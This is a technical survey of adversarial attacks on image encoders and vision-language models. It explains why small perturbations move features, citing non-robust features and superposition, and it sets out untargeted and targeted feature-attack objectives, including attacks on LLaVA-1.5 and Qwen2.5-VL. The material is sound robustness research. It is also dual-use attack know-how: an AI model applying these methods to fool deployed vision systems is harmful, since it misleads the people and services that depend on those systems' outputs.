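- In the VGG networks, it was most often between the fourth and fifth groups on CIFAR-100, but at the first group on ImageNet.

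Yun and colleagues therefore say that the pattern depends on the setting, and they haven't validated it for encoders trained like DINO. Concentrated growth is compatible with the smoother curves from vision transformers, because a displacement can increase at nearly every layer and still increase much more at one or two.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training brings clean and attacked features closer together. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, used CKA to compare networks trained on CIFAR images with and without labels. Clean and attacked features differed markedly after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they were very similar, whichever training objective the network used. Networks whose clean and attacked features were more similar in the layers near the end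 also tended to be more robust.

CKA could miss a swap of classes, but Su and colleagues' work on neural collapse makes that explanation unlikely. In their adversarially trained networks, the class averages for clean and attacked images were almost the same, although individual images were more spread out around them. However, these were training images, and such networks can learn to label every attacked training image correctly, while attacks on new images succeed more often.

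The ratios of Dong and colleagues also moved towards 1 after adversarial training, as the table above shows. Their training loss penalized the distance between clean and attacked features, so we would expect some improvement. More importantly, they tested the retrained networks on images made to fool the original ones. A new one-step attack with a budget of 5/255 reduced the retrained networks' accuracy to between 4 and 10 percent. The small displacements on the old images are therefore poor evidence that the retrained networks' features would stay in place under an attack designed for those networks.

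Averages over all attacked images also combine successful attacks with failed ones. More attacks fail against a more robust network, so its average displacement could shrink even if each successful attack moved the features as far as in a less robust one. To measure how far successful attacks move a robust network's features, researchers would have to average over those attacks alone.

The layers with the largest displacement may not be the ones that make a network vulnerable. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) retrained some layers of adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, retraining just the first two modules removed the robustness and hardly affected clean accuracy. On ImageNet, later modules mattered more. In the CIFAR-10 networks, at least, an attack's success depends heavily on the early layers, even though Su and colleagues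 found that the class averages in early layers still sort many attacked images correctly.

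## Why can a tiny input change move the features so far?

Researchers don't agree on a single explanation, and more than one may be right. The leading candidates are the large number of pixels, patterns in the training images that predict the label but that small changes can disrupt, and the overlap that results when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Many small changes add up

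*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from a single weighted sum, w · x, of the kind that every layer computes. A perturbation δ changes this sum by w · δ. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker increases it most by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. If the image has n values and the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by

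ε · m · n.

The limit on each value is the same for small and large images, but the effect on the sum grows in proportion to n.

For example, suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255. A colour image of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 values, so an attacker can change the sum by at most 0.09. With the 150,528 values of the panda photograph, the limit is 47. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel and the sum would typically move by only about 0.12. With an L2 budget, which limits the perturbation as a whole, the largest change grows only with the square root of the number of values.

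If the cause is many small input changes adding up, linear classifiers should be vulnerable too, and a single gradient step should often be enough to fool a deep network. Both predictions held. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate got 99 percent wrong after an attack with a budget of 0.25, which left the digits readable. The same kind of one-step attack made a deeper network misclassify 89.4 percent of digits. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. But deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances, partly because their designers chose simple units that are easy to train.

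Training the deeper network on random noise of the same size hardly helped, and its error rate under attack stayed between 86 and 90 percent. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9 percent, at least for one-step attacks. The number of pixels therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the images were the same size and the network had the same kind of nearly linear units. Having many pixels gives an attacker many small changes to combine, but the weights determine how much effect those changes have together. We still need to know why ordinary training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

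### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that the weights come from the data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. Some of these patterns are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

Their definition of a feature is broader than a number that a layer outputs. It covers any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define:

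- a useful feature, for which the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- a robustly useful feature, for which the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image
- a non-robust feature, which is useful but whose average falls below zero under those worst perturbations.

If y · f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature then points to the wrong class.

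They also analysed a simple case with normally distributed data, which helps explain why a classifier would rely so heavily on a faint pattern. Suppose a classifier uses two independent measurements of an image. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates ordinary images more reliably. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical image of the first class scores 1 · 1 + 40 · 0.1 = 5. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to −3 and changes the prediction, while lowering the first by 0.2 reduces it only to 4.8.

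To find out whether real attacks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that all seemed to have the wrong label:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Run a targeted attack until an ordinary classifier predicts "cat". The picture still looks like a dog.
3. Store the attacked image with the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way.
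5. Test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| attacked images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| attacked images, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers did far better, so the perturbations must have contained information that a network can use to recognize real cats. The lowest accuracies are arguably the best evidence, because they came from training sets in which every dog had the same wrong label, such as "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible content of those images would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. With random targets, the perturbations can pick up some ordinary visible information, although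 Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar images should learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images attacked with a ResNet-50. The better a design then did on clean images, the more often attacks made on the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that design.

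In a further experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained encoder gave it nearly the same features as the original. An ordinary classifier trained on these images was considerably more robust than usual. A classifier trained on images made with an ordinary encoder was accurate but had almost no robustness.

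Li and Li (2024) proved in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that, for a simplified case, ordinary training favours fragile patterns. Their artificial images consist of patches. Each class has a robust pattern that is strong but appears in few patches, and a fragile one that is weak but appears in many. Under ordinary training, a two-layer network mainly learns the fragile pattern, because its many weak appearances add up to more than the robust pattern's few strong ones. Adversarial training suppresses the network's learning of the fragile pattern and strengthens its learning of the robust one. The proof depends on these assumptions about the images, which Li and Li motivate by comparison with photographs, where a cat's ears fill only a few patches and faint texture fills many.

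### Do other ways of training use the same patterns?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues objected that the tests of usefulness had used only classifiers trained with labels. They repeated the image-matching procedure to make one dataset with robust features and one with non-robust features. They then trained encoders on each dataset in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise (a diffusion model). They used a linear probe to measure how useful each encoder's output was for classification.

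Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by that of an encoder trained in the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even if they had the same design. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

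This limits the earlier claim without refuting it. Classifiers trained on the relabelled images still recognised real, unmodified ones, which would be unlikely if the patterns were meaningless quirks of one network. Training without labels may do little to make an encoder keep a faint pattern that only helps with classification, so the encoder's failure to learn that pattern doesn't prove the pattern is uninformative.

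Their second objection is stronger. They tested models trained on the supposedly robust datasets against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is more reliable than PGD alone, with a budget of 4/255. One classifier trained with labels scored 12.37 percent, and the lowest robust accuracy among encoders trained in the four ways on images from a robust classifier was 0.23 percent. So either the procedure left fragile patterns in the images, or the data aren't the only source of vulnerability.

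If shortcuts specific to training with labels were the main problem, encoders trained without labels should be much harder to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven such encoders, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to one trained with labels. In the main comparison, all eight were ResNet-50s. Averaged over several attacks on ImageNet, the seven lost 46 to 57 percent of their accuracy, and the one trained with labels lost 55 percent. When the task was outlining objects, the seven lost 73 to 76 percent, and the one trained with labels lost 78 percent.

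The small advantage of training without labels wasn't consistent. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 with linear probes, the encoder trained with labels lost 53 percent of its accuracy, while the other seven encoders lost 58 to 79 percent. Çağatan and colleagues didn't test which patterns the attacks used. Their results are compatible with the idea that each way of training has its own fragile patterns, but make it unlikely that labels cause the vulnerability.

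### More concepts than dimensions

If a network represents each concept as a direction, a layer that outputs 512 numbers has room for at most 512 concepts at right angles to one another. A network that needs more concepts can let the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If concept i has direction v_i and strength a_i, and each direction has length 1, measuring concept j gives

a_j + the sum over all other concepts i of a_i (v_i · v_j).

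The second part, interference, usually stays small because few concepts are present in any one image. But an attacker can slightly activate many concepts at once, in combinations that natural images don't contain, so that their interference adds up.

Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers, each number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear encoder W_e compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and a linear head scores the classes. Because the task has an exact rule, the correct answer can be recalculated after an attack. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction but not the correct answer.

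The best perturbation for raising the score of class k relative to class j follows from three steps:

1. A perturbation δ moves the features by W_e δ.
2. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by (w_k − w_j) · W_e δ, which equals δ · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). Here w_k and w_j are the head's weights for the two classes.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a δ of fixed length has the greatest effect when it points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

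With an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is

δ* = ε · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) / ‖W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖.

The attack changes input i in proportion to v_i · (w_k − w_j), where v_i is now the direction in which that input moves the features. In the trained networks, the v_i of a class's inputs nearly match the head's weights for that class, so the overlap between classes determines which inputs the attacker should change.

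Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two small networks that have three classes and two dimensions. In both, the directions for classes 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The direction for class 3 is (0.71, 0.71) in network A and (0.71, −0.71) in network B. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, w_2 − w_1 is (−1, 1). If each class has one input, the attacker's best change to the three inputs is proportional to (−1, 1, 0) in network A and (−1, 1, −1.41) in network B. In network B, the input for class 3 changes the most, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target. With an L2 budget of 1, the attacker can shift the difference between the scores for classes 1 and 2 by 1.41 in network A and by 2 in network B.

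The perturbations that PGD found in the trained networks closely matched the formula. Their average cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about 0. The match is only limited evidence for superposition, because W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is also the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients. Its perturbations should therefore roughly match the formula in any linear network, with or without overlap.

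Removing the compression is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any budget tested. The best perturbation then simply lowers the evidence for class j and raises the evidence for class k, so when the prediction changes, the correct answer changes with it. Robust accuracy fell as the compression increased:

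| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100 percent, presumably because of ordinary mistakes and perturbations that changed the correct answer.

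Superposition may also explain transfer. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently, and attacks on one fooled another only 5 percent of the time. When the inputs for pairs of classes tended to be active together, the rate was 33 percent. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and the rate reached 98 percent. The arrangements only need to match up to a rotation Q, because a rotation of both the encoder's output and the head's weights cancels out:

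(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

### From the artificial task to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the head. For an attack from class s to class t, they calculated w_c · (w_t − w_s) for every other class c, which measures how much class c overlaps with the direction of the attack. They compared this overlap with how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards class c, as measured by the network's gradients.

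On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The same trend appeared in other network designs and without a narrow layer. In the latter case, penalising large weights more heavily reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

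But the CIFAR-10 networks didn't become much harder to attack as the layer widened. With a budget of 2/255, their robust accuracy was 11.5 percent at the narrowest width and 13.8 percent at the widest, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6 to 89.1 percent. Overlap in the head therefore helps predict which other classes an attack will affect, but it doesn't explain how vulnerable these networks are. Part of the correlation may also come from the width itself, because an attack in a two-dimensional layer has few directions available besides the one towards the target class.

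Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, since the experiment didn't change those layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. In their view, an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in many networks that may be something other than superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions. Their small networks compress 100 concepts into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. The less often each concept is present, the more concepts these networks store in the same space. As Gorton and Lewis made concepts rarer, both the overlap and the damage from attacks increased, except that vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks arranged concepts in pairs that pointed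 in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then trained the same networks adversarially. These networks stored fewer concepts per dimension. In the pair Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Many adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their overlap would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements are safer than others, which agrees with the example of networks A and B.

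No one can yet measure superposition directly in real image classifiers or adjust it at will, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a substitute. These are networks trained to rebuild a layer's features from a small number of concepts out of a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the features of adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than those of the ordinary version. Gorton and Lewis interpret the difference as a sign of less superposition in the adversarially trained networks and know of no other explanation. But a network that has stopped using fragile patterns may have fewer concepts, so the explanation based on non-robust features could predict the same result.

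They also counted how many dictionary concepts were active in attacked images. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping concepts. A one-step attack raised it to only 128. This may be because the one-step attack is weaker, but it means an attack doesn't always activate many more concepts.

### How the explanations fit together

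The explanation that small changes add up is compatible with the other two. Fragile patterns and overlapping concepts are two reasons a network might give weight to things that an attacker can easily change, and high dimensionality lets the attacker change many of them at once.

Non-robust features and superposition can also occur together. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes how some non-robust features respond to small, apparently meaningless patterns but are tied to visible ones, while others respond to independent artefacts in the data. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with directions that affect the decision.

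Neither cause requires the other, at least in simple models. Li and Li's artificial images have patterns at right angles and enough dimensions for all of them, yet ordinary training produces a vulnerable network. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, every input is real evidence for a class, and vulnerability appears only when the network has to compress the inputs.

Researchers could separate the explanations in real networks by reducing the overlap in every layer while keeping the data and accuracy the same. Robustness should rise substantially if superposition is the main cause, but change little if fragile patterns are, because those patterns would still predict the labels. The experiment with a narrow layer before the head was similar to this test, and robustness hardly changed, but it tested only one layer.

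The opposite experiment would keep the network the same and remove the fragile patterns from the data. The datasets made with robust encoders were an attempt at this. Networks trained on them did poorly under AutoAttack, which is evidence against a purely data-based explanation. This evidence isn't decisive, because the encoders were only partly robust.

Training on relabelled attacked images can show whether an attack contains information about its target class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks fail this test, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. But passing the test doesn't rule out superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that a new network could also learn something useful from an attack that works through interference, because the attack activates combinations of concepts that are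 useful on real images. One could check this with the artificial networks, where the overlap is known. If they are right, a new network trained on relabelled attacks should learn to classify clean inputs much better when both networks arrange their classes in the same way than when the arrangements differ.

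## How is an untargeted attack on features written?

An untargeted feature attack makes the distance between the clean and the attacked features as large as the budget allows. For a layer l with features g_l(x), the problem is

maximise D(g_l(x + δ), g_l(x)) over all δ of size at most ε,

where D is a distance such as the squared L2 distance or the cosine distance. PGD can solve it with little change. The attacker computes the clean features once, runs the altered image only as far as layer l in each round, and follows the gradient of D.

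This objective includes neither the correct class y nor the head h. Anyone who has downloaded an encoder can therefore attack it with unlabelled photographs, without knowing what other people use it for. However, the attacker has less control over the result, because the objective doesn't include any decision boundary. As the two-dimensional example showed, a large displacement can leave every score unchanged.

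### Why the search needs a random start

A label attack can start from the clean image, as the fast gradient sign method does. A feature attack that starts there may never move. For the squared L2 distance, the gradient with respect to δ is

2Jᵀ(g_l(x + δ) − g_l(x)),

where the matrix J contains the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value. At δ = 0 the two feature vectors are equal, so the gradient is zero for every pixel and PGD stays where it is. The cosine distance has the same problem. It is 0 at the clean image and can't be negative, so the clean image lies at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. The ordinary L2 distance, without the square, comes to a sharp point there and has no gradient at all.

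For example, suppose an image has one pixel and its only feature is three times the pixel's value. If the attack changes the pixel by δ, the squared distance between the clean and attacked features is 9δ², and its slope is 18δ. An attack that starts at δ = 0.001 raises the pixel to the upper edge of the budget, and one that starts at δ = −0.001 lowers it to the lower edge. Both edges move the feature equally far from its clean value. At δ = 0 the slope is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, so the attack starts from a small random perturbation instead.

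With many pixels, the starting noise also contains components that the attack can amplify. A small perturbation δ moves the features by about Jδ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, so the gradient of the squared feature distance is about 2JᵀJδ. Multiplying by JᵀJ amplifies the parts of the noise to which the features respond most. Repeated steps gradually turn the noise into a pattern that follows the encoder's most sensitive directions.

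### Distance in length or in direction

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, used the L2 distance in an attack called neural representation distortion. With F_k(x) for the output of layer k, it maximises

‖F_k(x′) − F_k(x)‖₂.

The first step adds random noise, and each later round is a PGD step of the full size ε.

The longer a simple iterative label attack ran on one network, the less it displaced the features and the less often it fooled a second network. Naseer and colleagues therefore maximised the displacement directly, using VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their attack reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 from 95.3 to 5.1 percent, while the best label attack made on the same surrogate reduced it to 12.9 percent. Against one adversarially trained network, however, the feature attack was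 weaker, leaving 75.3 percent accuracy compared with 56.3 percent for the best label attack.

The results were also mixed when the attacker had the target's own weights. On a CIFAR-10 network, label attacks reduced accuracy to 2.5 percent, while the feature attack reduced it only to 11.9 percent. On handwritten digits, the feature attack was much stronger than the label attacks.

One drawback of the L2 distance is that the attacker can increase it just by making the feature vector longer. Changing (3, 4) to (6, 8) moves the vector by 5, but its direction stays the same, and a linear head without bias terms predicts the same class. The cosine distance for this change is zero, so an attacker who maximises cosine distance has to change the vector's direction. If the original and attacked vectors both have length 1, the choice of distance makes no difference, because the squared L2 distance is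 then twice the cosine distance.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared distance measures by attacking the patch vectors of the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. It scored the model's captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

| Distance the attack maximises | CIDEr, budget 2/255 | CIDEr, budget 4/255 | Accuracy on questions, 2/255 | Accuracy on questions, 4/255 |
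|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| L2 | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4% | 33.2% |
| cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9% | 38.4% |

The cosine distance did the most damage in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which used questions at the larger budget, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, did more. Mei and colleagues suggest that the L2 distance may concentrate the change in a few dimensions that the projector hardly uses, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

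Another possible reason is that CLIP's training compares vectors by their direction, so direction may carry more of the meaning than length does. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) use this argument to justify an attack that minimises the sum of the cosine similarities between each clean patch vector and its attacked version. Treating each patch separately spreads the damage over the whole image and prevents a few long vectors from dominating the objective. On CLIP encoders, the attack did considerably more damage than one using an adapted L2 objective. The advantage might be smaller for an encoder whose training doesn't compare directions.

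### Flattening the features

Dispersion reduction doesn't measure a distance from the clean features at all. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, started from an analogy with contrast. Objects become hard to recognise in a photograph with very low contrast, so perhaps later layers can't recognise anything in a feature map whose values are nearly equal. Their attack solves

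minimise Std(F_k(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where Std is the standard deviation of all the layer's outputs. It can start from the clean image, because the standard deviation of ordinary features normally has a non-zero gradient. An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), points out that the attack reaches its optimum when all the values are the same.

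Suppose a layer has features a = (4, 1, 1), and a linear head has weights (1, 0, 0) for class c and (0, 1, 1) for class j. Class c wins by 4 to 2. Moving every feature halfway towards the average of 2 gives (3, 1.5, 1.5) and a tie at 3. Flattening the features completely gives (2, 2, 2), and class j wins by 4 to 2.

Lu and colleagues also give a general argument for linear scores:

1. A small step that reduces the standard deviation moves each feature towards the average ā. The change in the features is proportional to −(a − ā).
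2. The score of class c therefore changes in proportion to −w_c · (a − ā).
3. This product is proportional to the covariance of w_c and a. For a step of size α along the gradient, the change is −α · Cov(w_c, a) / Std(a).

The published formula has an additional factor of 2√(n − 1), where n is the number of features, but the sign is the same. The class's score falls if its weights are high where the features are high, as one would expect for the winning class. The prediction may still be correct, because the scores of rival classes may fall too. The same reasoning helps explain why the attack needs no particular task, since any later unit that responds strongly to the clean features should respond less after the attack.

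Lu and colleagues ran 30 tests on object detectors, using a budget of 16/255 and surrogates trained to classify images. Average precision, the usual score for detectors, fell to a mean of 12.8 under dispersion reduction and 16.7 under the best competing label attack. On Google's commercial image-labelling service, dispersion reduction left the top label unchanged for 23 of 100 images, compared with 39 for the best label attack.

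### Which layer to attack

The early examples, neural representation distortion and dispersion reduction, both attack a middle layer, the seventh of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers. Lu and colleagues found that attacking middle layers did more damage than attacking layers near either end, and also reduced the features' standard deviation the most. They argue that the pixel budget limits how much an attack can change the first layers, while the last layers already have a low standard deviation. Naseer and colleagues tried attacking several layers at once and found little benefit for the extra computation. However, Hu and colleagues attack all 12 blocks of a CLIP transformer, so the best choice of layer for VGG-16 may not be the best for newer encoders.

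An attack on one layer doesn't necessarily disrupt the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a linear probe on each layer of a ResNet-152 and then attacked the probes one at a time. Each attack mostly affected layers near the probe it targeted. But each attack only needed to change one probe's predicted label. Neural representation distortion and dispersion reduction disturb a whole layer, which should leave later layers with less usable information.

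In a transformer, the attacker also has to choose which vectors to attack. LLaVA-1.5 takes CIDEr-scored captions from CLIP's patch vectors and ignores its class token. With a budget of 2/255 and the cosine distance, Mei and colleagues reduced CIDEr to 10.8 by attacking the patches, but only to 43.6 by attacking the class token. Attacking both gave 22.0, presumably because part of the budget went into a vector that the language model never receives.

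### The Feature Disruptive Attack

*FDA* (Feature Disruptive Attack; Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) describes an attack on every layer at once. The attack assumes that a feature with a high value probably supports the current prediction. It therefore lowers the high features and raises the low ones, to remove evidence for the real content and add evidence for absent content.

A convolutional layer outputs several numbers, called channels, for each position in the image. For layer i, the attack works as follows:

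1. Run the clean image through the network and average the channels at each position.
2. Put every feature above the average for its position into a set S_i, and every feature below it into a set R_i.
3. Keep these sets fixed and adjust the image to increase

L_i = log ‖features in R_i‖₂ − log ‖features in S_i‖₂.

The full objective sums L_i over all layers that apply a non-linear rule. For example, suppose a layer has one position with channels (4, 3, 0.5, 0.5). The average is 2, so S_i contains 4 and 3, with length 5, and R_i contains the other two, with length 0.71. L_i is −1.96. If the attack changes the features to (0.5, 0.5, 4, 3), L_i becomes 1.96. Doubling all four numbers would leave L_i unchanged, so the attacker can't succeed just by scaling up all the features.

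High features don't always support the prediction, and Ganeshan and colleagues present the rule as a usable approximation. They tried other thresholds, including the median, but the average at each position worked best.

### What label attacks leave behind

The main finding is that the label attacks Ganeshan and colleagues used for comparison changed the label on most images but left much of the original content readable in the features. A successful attack therefore doesn't have to ruin the features, even if it moves them a long way.

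Part of the evidence comes from feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given feature vector, with a penalty on unnatural-looking images. At a late layer of Inception v3, inverting the features of an image attacked with PGD produced nearly the same picture as inverting the clean features. When the image was attacked with the Feature Disruptive Attack instead, the original content was unrecognisable in the resulting picture.

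These pictures are suggestive but hard to interpret. Feature inversion searches for an image whose features match those of the attacked image. The attacked image itself is an exact match and still looks like the original, so a perfect search could return a recognisable picture after any of these attacks. The pictures show what one particular search recovered, which may be less than the features contain.

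Two measures compare how the class scores rank all 1,000 classes, from most to least probable, before and after the attack. The new label's old rank is the position the final prediction held before the attack, and the old label's new rank is the position to which the original prediction falls. If an attack changes "panda" to "gibbon", which was originally in 40th place, and panda drops to 3rd, the two measures are 40 and 3. Ganeshan and colleagues average each measure over the images whose labels changed. High values on both mean that the new prediction was originally an unlikely class and that the network lost most of its evidence for the original one.

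The table gives results for ResNet-152. The cosine distances compare clean and attacked features just before the output layer, for an attack with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The other columns are for an attack with a budget of 4/255 and five steps.

| Attack | Cosine distance | Labels changed | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, lower the predicted class's probability | 0.49 | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
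| PGD, reverse the margin over the strongest rival | 0.37 | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, aim for the least likely class | 0.60 | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.81 | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The margin attack usually chose a class that was already near the top and left the original class close behind. The attack that aimed for the least likely class produced very different labels, but the original class still ranked 90th on average, in the top tenth. Only the Feature Disruptive Attack scored high on both measures. Its advantage in cosine distance was much smaller on Inception v3, where it reached 0.55 and the label attacks reached 0.41 to 0.51.

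Captions are the most direct test of whether another system can still use the features. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Inception v3 and gave the images to Show-and-Tell, a captioning model built on a further-trained copy of the same encoder. Its CIDEr score was 103.2 on clean images, between 47.1 and 49.2 under three label attacks, and 4.9 under the Feature Disruptive Attack. An image of white noise scored 2.8, so the Feature Disruptive Attack left almost no usable content.

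But the attacks had to transfer to an encoder whose weights had changed, so some of the content may have survived only because the label attacks transferred poorly. A second test, with full access to the captioning model, supports this. A label attack reduced CIDEr from 94.9 to 31.7, about a third of the clean score, compared with nearly half in the first test. It still did far less damage than the Feature Disruptive Attack, which reduced CIDEr to 4.1. An attack designed specifically for captioning reduced it to 10.8.

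Attacks sometimes move features almost exactly to another class, as in the neural collapse experiments of Su and colleagues. All the training images in a class had nearly the same features there, so the features held little information besides the class for an attack to leave intact. ImageNet encoders keep much more information about each picture than those networks did. A label attack can therefore move their features across a decision boundary while leaving other directions, which a captioning model can use, largely unchanged.

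### Later evidence, including transformers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan confirmed in 2024 that content survives in the intermediate layers of a ResNet. They attacked the final classifier of a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and read each layer with its own linear probe. The probes' accuracy fell only slightly except in the very last layers, the only ones where the target class became more probable. An attack aimed at any one probe reduced that probe's accuracy to zero, so relying on a single intermediate layer isn't a defence by itself.

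The evidence from transformers is less direct. Fully repeating the 2019 experiment would mean attacking the same transformer encoder with a label attack and a feature attack, using equal budgets, and then comparing the captions that another model writes from the results. Mei and colleagues come close to this. They report that attacks on LLaVA-1.5's captioning loss did little harm to its answers to questions about the same images, and attacks on its answers did little harm to its captions. The attacked features must therefore have kept much of what the other task needed. But these attacks used the output of the whole language model, and Mei and colleagues didn't compare them with a label attack on a classifier.

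Even the targeted feature attack that Islam and colleagues ran on ViT-B left part of the network's processing intact. In the late layers, up to 60 to 70 percent of the most important units for an attacked image weren't among the most important for the clean one, but the rest were among the most important for both.

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. They tried to make it describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." with a budget of 16/255, first attacking the image encoder alone and then the whole model. The word "coconut" appeared in only 38 of the captions, but the encoder's output had moved towards it even for images where the attack failed. When they interpreted that output using the language model's vocabulary of about 152,000 entries, "coconut" rose by an average of 3,619 places for a sample of the failures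 and 5,724 for the successes.

Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the success of such an attack depends largely on the language model. However, they counted an image as resistant if the attack on the encoder failed to reach a set loss, so some of the resistance may come from the encoder, which weakens their conclusion. The experiment also covers only one model and one target phrase, but its result agrees with the 2019 finding that features can move noticeably and still support a correct description.

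## How is a targeted attack on features written?

A targeted feature attack makes an image's features match features that the attacker has chosen. The usual choice is the features of a second photograph, called the guide image. With x_t for the guide, the problem is

minimise ‖g_l(x + δ) − g_l(x_t)‖² over all δ of size at most ε.

If x is the panda photograph and the guide shows a fire engine, a good solution still looks like a panda, but layer l outputs nearly the same numbers for it as for the fire engine. The objective includes neither a label nor the head.

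A targeted attack can start from the clean image, unlike an attack that maximises the distance from the clean features. The clean image's features already differ from the guide's, so the gradient at the clean image normally isn't zero.

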